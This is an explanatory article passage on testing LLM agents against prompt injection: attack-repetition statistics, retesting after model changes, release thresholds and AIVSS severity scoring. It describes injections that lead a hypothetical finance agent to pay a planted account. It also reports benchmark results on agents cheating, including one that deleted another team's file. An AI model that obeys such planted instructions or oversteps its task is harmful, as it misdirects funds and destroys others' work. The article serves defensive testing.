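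Somebody also has to decide whether a result matters. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. That is a sensible way to study a model's behaviour, but a business needs to know what damage the response would cause. If the finance agent reveals a supplier's name, the tester needs to know whether the company already publishes it. OpenAI says it will keep using human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. In *Expert-Led Adversarial Testing for AI Systems*, Lakera offers testing by its own researchers.

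### The arithmetic of repetition

Software's most obvious advantage is that it can keep trying. The calculation for Milliman's filter applies to any attack. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. In eight tries, the average for a manual session on Crucible, the chance is 8%. By the same reasoning, 300 failures in a row are good evidence that the success rate is below 1%, though they can't show that it is zero.

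Repeating an identical attack can be worthwhile because models usually choose their words partly at random. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, run each attack several times to estimate how often it works. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI hardened with GPT-Red. At that rate, 100 independent tries would have a 98% chance of at least one success.

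Similar attacks tend to fail together, though, so 300 variations on one idea are far less useful than 300 independent tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the same text was sent 100 times to a model with its randomness turned off. The replies could differ only through small irregularities in the computing, so the 100 tries were little more useful than one. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses, which is an easy check on any tool advertised as running thousands of attacks.

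An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own probability of success. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is 1%, but 100 tries at each scenario will break about 10% of the scenarios, rather than the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% chance per try. Further tries will add almost nothing.

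Running more attacks can't reveal a weakness to a type of attack that nobody tried. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, but a success was not necessarily a new discovery, because some attack strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios. Li (2025), in *Guarding the Age of Agents*, found that adding more attack algorithms after the first 15 barely raised the success rate, and concluded that the 15 already covered the different routes. The results would look the same if all 15 missed the same type of attack. For example, testing with a million poisoned supplier documents would never show that the finance agent trusts forged messages from the records agent.

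## Repeating tests during development and ranking what they find

The closest Giguere has come to a full testing programme is the June 2026 webinar he hosted, with Fiedler as the speaker. Check Point promised that it would cover scoping a system, attacking it, finding failures, turning them into fixes and repeating the work as the system changes. In its announcement of the series, Lakera complained that most AI security testing "happens too late", after a product has shipped. The event listing, Check Point's *AI Security Masters E10* (2026), doesn't link to a recording, so none of the wording can be credited to Giguere or Fiedler.

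To scope a test of the finance agent, the tester writes down the model and its version, the prompt, the documents and memory the agent reads, the tools it can call, and its permissions. The tester also notes which of these an outsider can influence. The next two stages, simulating attacks and surfacing failures, follow the steps of an automated run.

If the agent pays the planted account, the team could make the payments service refuse any account missing from the supplier records, then repeat the attack. The team should also have the agent pay some ordinary invoices to check that the fix doesn't block them. Lakera's product page *Automated Red Teaming for AI* lists the steps as scoping, simulating and identifying risks, which leaves the fixing to the customer.

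### Why a result expires

A one-off exercise tests the system only as it is that day. Lakera warns on its product page that security "drifts silently" as models, prompts and capabilities change. Lakera has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells a remedy, but measurements from 2026 support it, at least for changes of model.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests 22 models as agents doing office work, with attacks planted in the tasks. PromptArmor also sells AI security, but its figures are useful for comparing versions because it ran all the models on the same benchmark.

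| Developer | Older model | Attacks that succeeded | Newer model | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 | Grok 4.7 | 33.3% ± 6.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 | GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% ± 6.9 | GLM-5.3 | 37.1% ± 6.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 31.4% ± 6.6 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% ± 7.1 |

A company that moved from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro would have made its agent easier to attack, at least on these tasks. The GLM difference is well within the margins of error and could be due to chance. The rates depend heavily on which attacks are used. GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.3% is almost nine times the 3.8% that The Decoder reported for a different set of injections, so a published score can't replace a test of the company's own application.

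Even a small version change can affect how often attacks succeed. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two kinds of automated jailbreak on three Anthropic models and found success rates of 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise. In these attacks the user tries to get harmful content out of the model; the tests did not cover injections hidden in documents. The three models mostly failed on different requests, so a list of one model's weaknesses does not reliably predict the next model's.

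Gray Swan, which ran the competition Dziemian and colleagues describe, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two Google models whose reports came out six days apart, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs. Nobody attacks the agent in this test, so it is only indirect evidence about injection, but it suggests that changing the model can change an agent's behaviour in ways an injection test would not measure.

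An application also needs a new test when it gains new tools. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few injections typed directly into the chat worked on GPT-5.6, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content. A test run before a chatbot could read email therefore doesn't show how it handles injections that arrive by email.

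The case for retesting after changes to prompts, data or permissions rests on how the systems work. A developer who shortens the finance agent's prompt may delete the instruction to distrust bank details in documents. New supplier documents arrive every day, and any of them can carry an attack. Changes to permissions are easier to overlook because they may not change the attack success rate. But if the agent gains the right to edit supplier records, an injection that once caused a single bad payment can redirect every later one.

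Some of these changes do not come from the company's developers, such as when a provider updates a model without changing its name. The team therefore needs to run tests on a schedule as well as after its own changes.

### Tests at each stage

Neither Giguere's posts nor the webinar announcements give a timetable for this. The arrangement below is ordinary DevSecOps practice applied to the finance agent.

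Each time a developer changes the prompt, the code, a tool or a permission, the pipeline runs a small set of known attacks. Trying 20 attacks three times each makes 60 runs, which take three minutes if each run lasts 30 seconds and ten go at once. Sixty runs are too few to distinguish a 2% success rate from 5%, since the expected numbers of successes are about one and three. They can show that somebody has switched off a defence by accident, because most of the attacks may then work. The set should also include normal invoices, because an agent that refuses everything would pass every attack test.

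Before a release, or when the model changes, the team runs several hundred attempts, including new attacks, and compares the results with the previous version's. The tests can run overnight.

After a major change, such as adding an agent, connecting a new source of documents or letting the application move money, human testers look for attack routes that the automated tests don't cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls red teaming "far from a silver bullet" and places it within a broader set of tests, so the pipeline should keep its ordinary scans for software flaws.

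When an attack succeeds in production, the team saves the document, the agent's memory, the tool calls and the versions of everything involved. It then removes personal data and reproduces the attack in the test copy. If the attack doesn't work there, the copy differs from production in a way that matters, and the team should find out how before relying on other results from the copy. Once the attack works in the copy, the team fixes the cause and adds the case to the small set as a regression test, which is repeated after each change to check that nothing has broken. It should also add several rewordings of the attack, since a fix may block only the original text.

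### A release check with 300 attempts

Suppose 6 of 300 attacks (2%) succeeded against the finance agent's last version and 15 of 300 (5%) succeed against the new one. Two runs of the same version can also give different counts. If the change had no effect, each of the 21 successes was equally likely to fall in either run, like 21 coin tosses, and 15 or more would fall in the new run about 4% of the time. That is good reason to suspect the change, but a team that releases every week would see such a result about twice a year from harmless changes alone.

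The team should decide before the run how high a count will stop a release. If the old version's true rate is 2%, stopping at 7 or more would block 39% of harmless changes. Stopping at 11 or more would block about 4% and still catch a real rise to 5% about 89% of the time.

The 2% baseline is uncertain because it is estimated from only six successes. The true rate could plausibly be 4%, in which case a harmless change would produce 11 or more successes about two-thirds of the time. Pooling several runs of the old version gives a better baseline. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but real counts vary more than this implies, so the threshold may need to be higher.

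Besides delaying the release, a false alarm makes somebody read the successful attacks and look for a cause that doesn't exist. After a few of these searches, developers will start overriding the check. The team could run another 300 attempts after an alarm and block the release only if both runs produce at least 11 successful attacks. That reduces the false alarm rate to under 0.2%, but if the attack success rate has really risen to 5%, the chance of catching the rise drops from 89% to 79%. More attempts per run would improve both figures but cost more.

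If the same 300 attacks ran against both versions, the team can learn more by comparing them one by one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, defines a drift statistic for this:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome version t produces for request x, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action, and D is the share of requests on which the two versions differ. In this example, the outcome is whether the attack succeeded. If the six old attacks still work and nine others now do too, D is 9/300, or 3%. All nine changes went the wrong way, which would happen by chance once in 512 times. If the six old attacks all fail and 15 different ones succeed, D is 7%, but the probability of at least 15 of the 21 changes going the wrong way by chance is again about 4%. The smaller drift is therefore much stronger evidence that the new version is worse.

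*RADE* also warns that D misses a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If an agent used to pay the right account and now pays the wrong one, D misses the change because the agent authorised a payment both times. To catch this, the check has to include the account number.

A count also gives every success the same weight, however serious it is. One confirmed payment to the planted account in the test copy should be enough to stop the release, because it proves that nothing outside the model blocked the payment.

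### Tuning to the test

A team that sees the same 300 attacks before every release will eventually fix its agent against them. The number of successful attacks falls to zero, but an attacker who words things differently may do as well as before. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, easily get past defences with reported attack success rates of 0%, and they plan to refresh their own benchmark every quarter. OpenAI says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the scores can barely improve further.

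Adding more attack examples may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more injection attacks made them easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

Changing the model makes an old test set particularly misleading. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) found that only 1.4% to 7.9% of attacks that drew harmful content from one generation of Google's Gemma models worked on another. Yet robustness didn't rise steadily from one generation to the next, though the paper calls that finding tentative because it rests on three repetitions. If agents behave similarly, most saved attacks that worked on the old model will fail on the new one, and the results will seem to show a large improvement even if the new model is just as vulnerable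 to attacks written for it.

*RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent regression set and a fresh one. The permanent set shows whether old failures have returned, and the fresh set better indicates how the agent would do against a new attacker. The team should also run the fresh attacks on the old version. Otherwise it can't tell whether a higher count comes from a weaker agent or better attacks, which is the problem with Franco's figure for Fable 5.1. The team can also hide some attacks from the developers, much as Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

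### Ranking the findings with AIVSS

In his post for Lakera, Giguere argues for using AIVSS to decide which failures to fix first, starting with the faults of CVSS, the usual 0 to 10 severity score. Teams treat CVSS as a full measure of risk, he writes, although it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. Different analysts also score the same flaw differently. CVSS is also bad at handling chained attacks, in which one weakness opens the way to another. This matters more for agents because they can carry out several steps by themselves.

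AIVSS combines the CVSS score with an agent risk score made up of ten factors, including autonomy, memory, access to tools and contact with other agents. Each factor counts 0, 0.5 or 1. Giguere gives the formula as

AIVSS = ((CVSS + agent risk score) / 2) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw. With a multiplier of 1, a moderate flaw (CVSS 5.0) in a highly autonomous agent (agent risk 8.5) scores 6.75, while a critical flaw (CVSS 9.8) in a simple agent (agent risk 2) scores 5.9. Averaging the CVSS and agent risk scores therefore rates the critical flaw as medium and ranks it below the moderate one. This is a serious fault in a score meant to add what CVSS leaves out, because an attacker who can take over a server through the critical flaw doesn't need the agent to be autonomous.

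The formula has since changed. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the new version in March 2026, and the security company Spektion still gave 0.8 as the version in mid-2026. OWASP now treats the CVSS score as a floor and lets the agent's abilities fill part of the gap between it and 10:

agent uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

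AIVSS = (CVSS + agent uplift) × mitigation factor

The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The table applies both formulas to the same two flaws, with no mitigation.

| Flaw | Giguere's formula, multiplier 1 | Version 0.8, no known exploit | Version 0.8, active attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS 5.0, factors total 8.5 | 6.75 | 7.1 | 9.3 |
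| CVSS 9.8, factors total 2 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

The critical flaw now keeps its critical rating. Only the mitigation factor can lower a flaw's score below its CVSS value. With strong protections, even a flaw that would otherwise score 10 drops to 6.7, which is medium, so a team should have to prove that its protections work before it applies the reduction.

Giguere writes that if attacks are active in the wild, "the score climbs". In version 0.8 the multiplier is 1.00 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 when a working demonstration exists and 0.50 when nobody has reported an exploit. He is right that a score can rise when attacks begin, but the multiplier never exceeds 1, so it can't raise the score above what CVSS and the ten factors give. The first flaw in the table scores 7.1 with no reported exploit and 9.3 under attack. At OWASP's default multiplier of 0.97 it already scores 9.1, so attacks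 add only 0.2.

OWASP tells users to rank findings by severity band and to treat scores of 9.4 and 9.7 as equal. It also says that when most of a score comes from the agent's abilities, the remedy is to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on the underlying flaw. This agrees with Giguere's 2026 emphasis on limiting how far a compromise can spread.

Version 0.8 is much less useful for ranking the flaws within one agent. If the finance agent's factors total 8.5 for every finding, then the score with active attacks and no mitigation is 8.5 + 0.15 × CVSS. Every flaw scores between 8.5 and 10, and the ranking is the same as with CVSS alone. The formula also has no term for how often an attack works, so an injection that succeeds once in 300 tries can score the same as one that succeeds every time. A team using AIVSS should record the measured success rate, and the damage the attack did in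 the test copy, next to each score.
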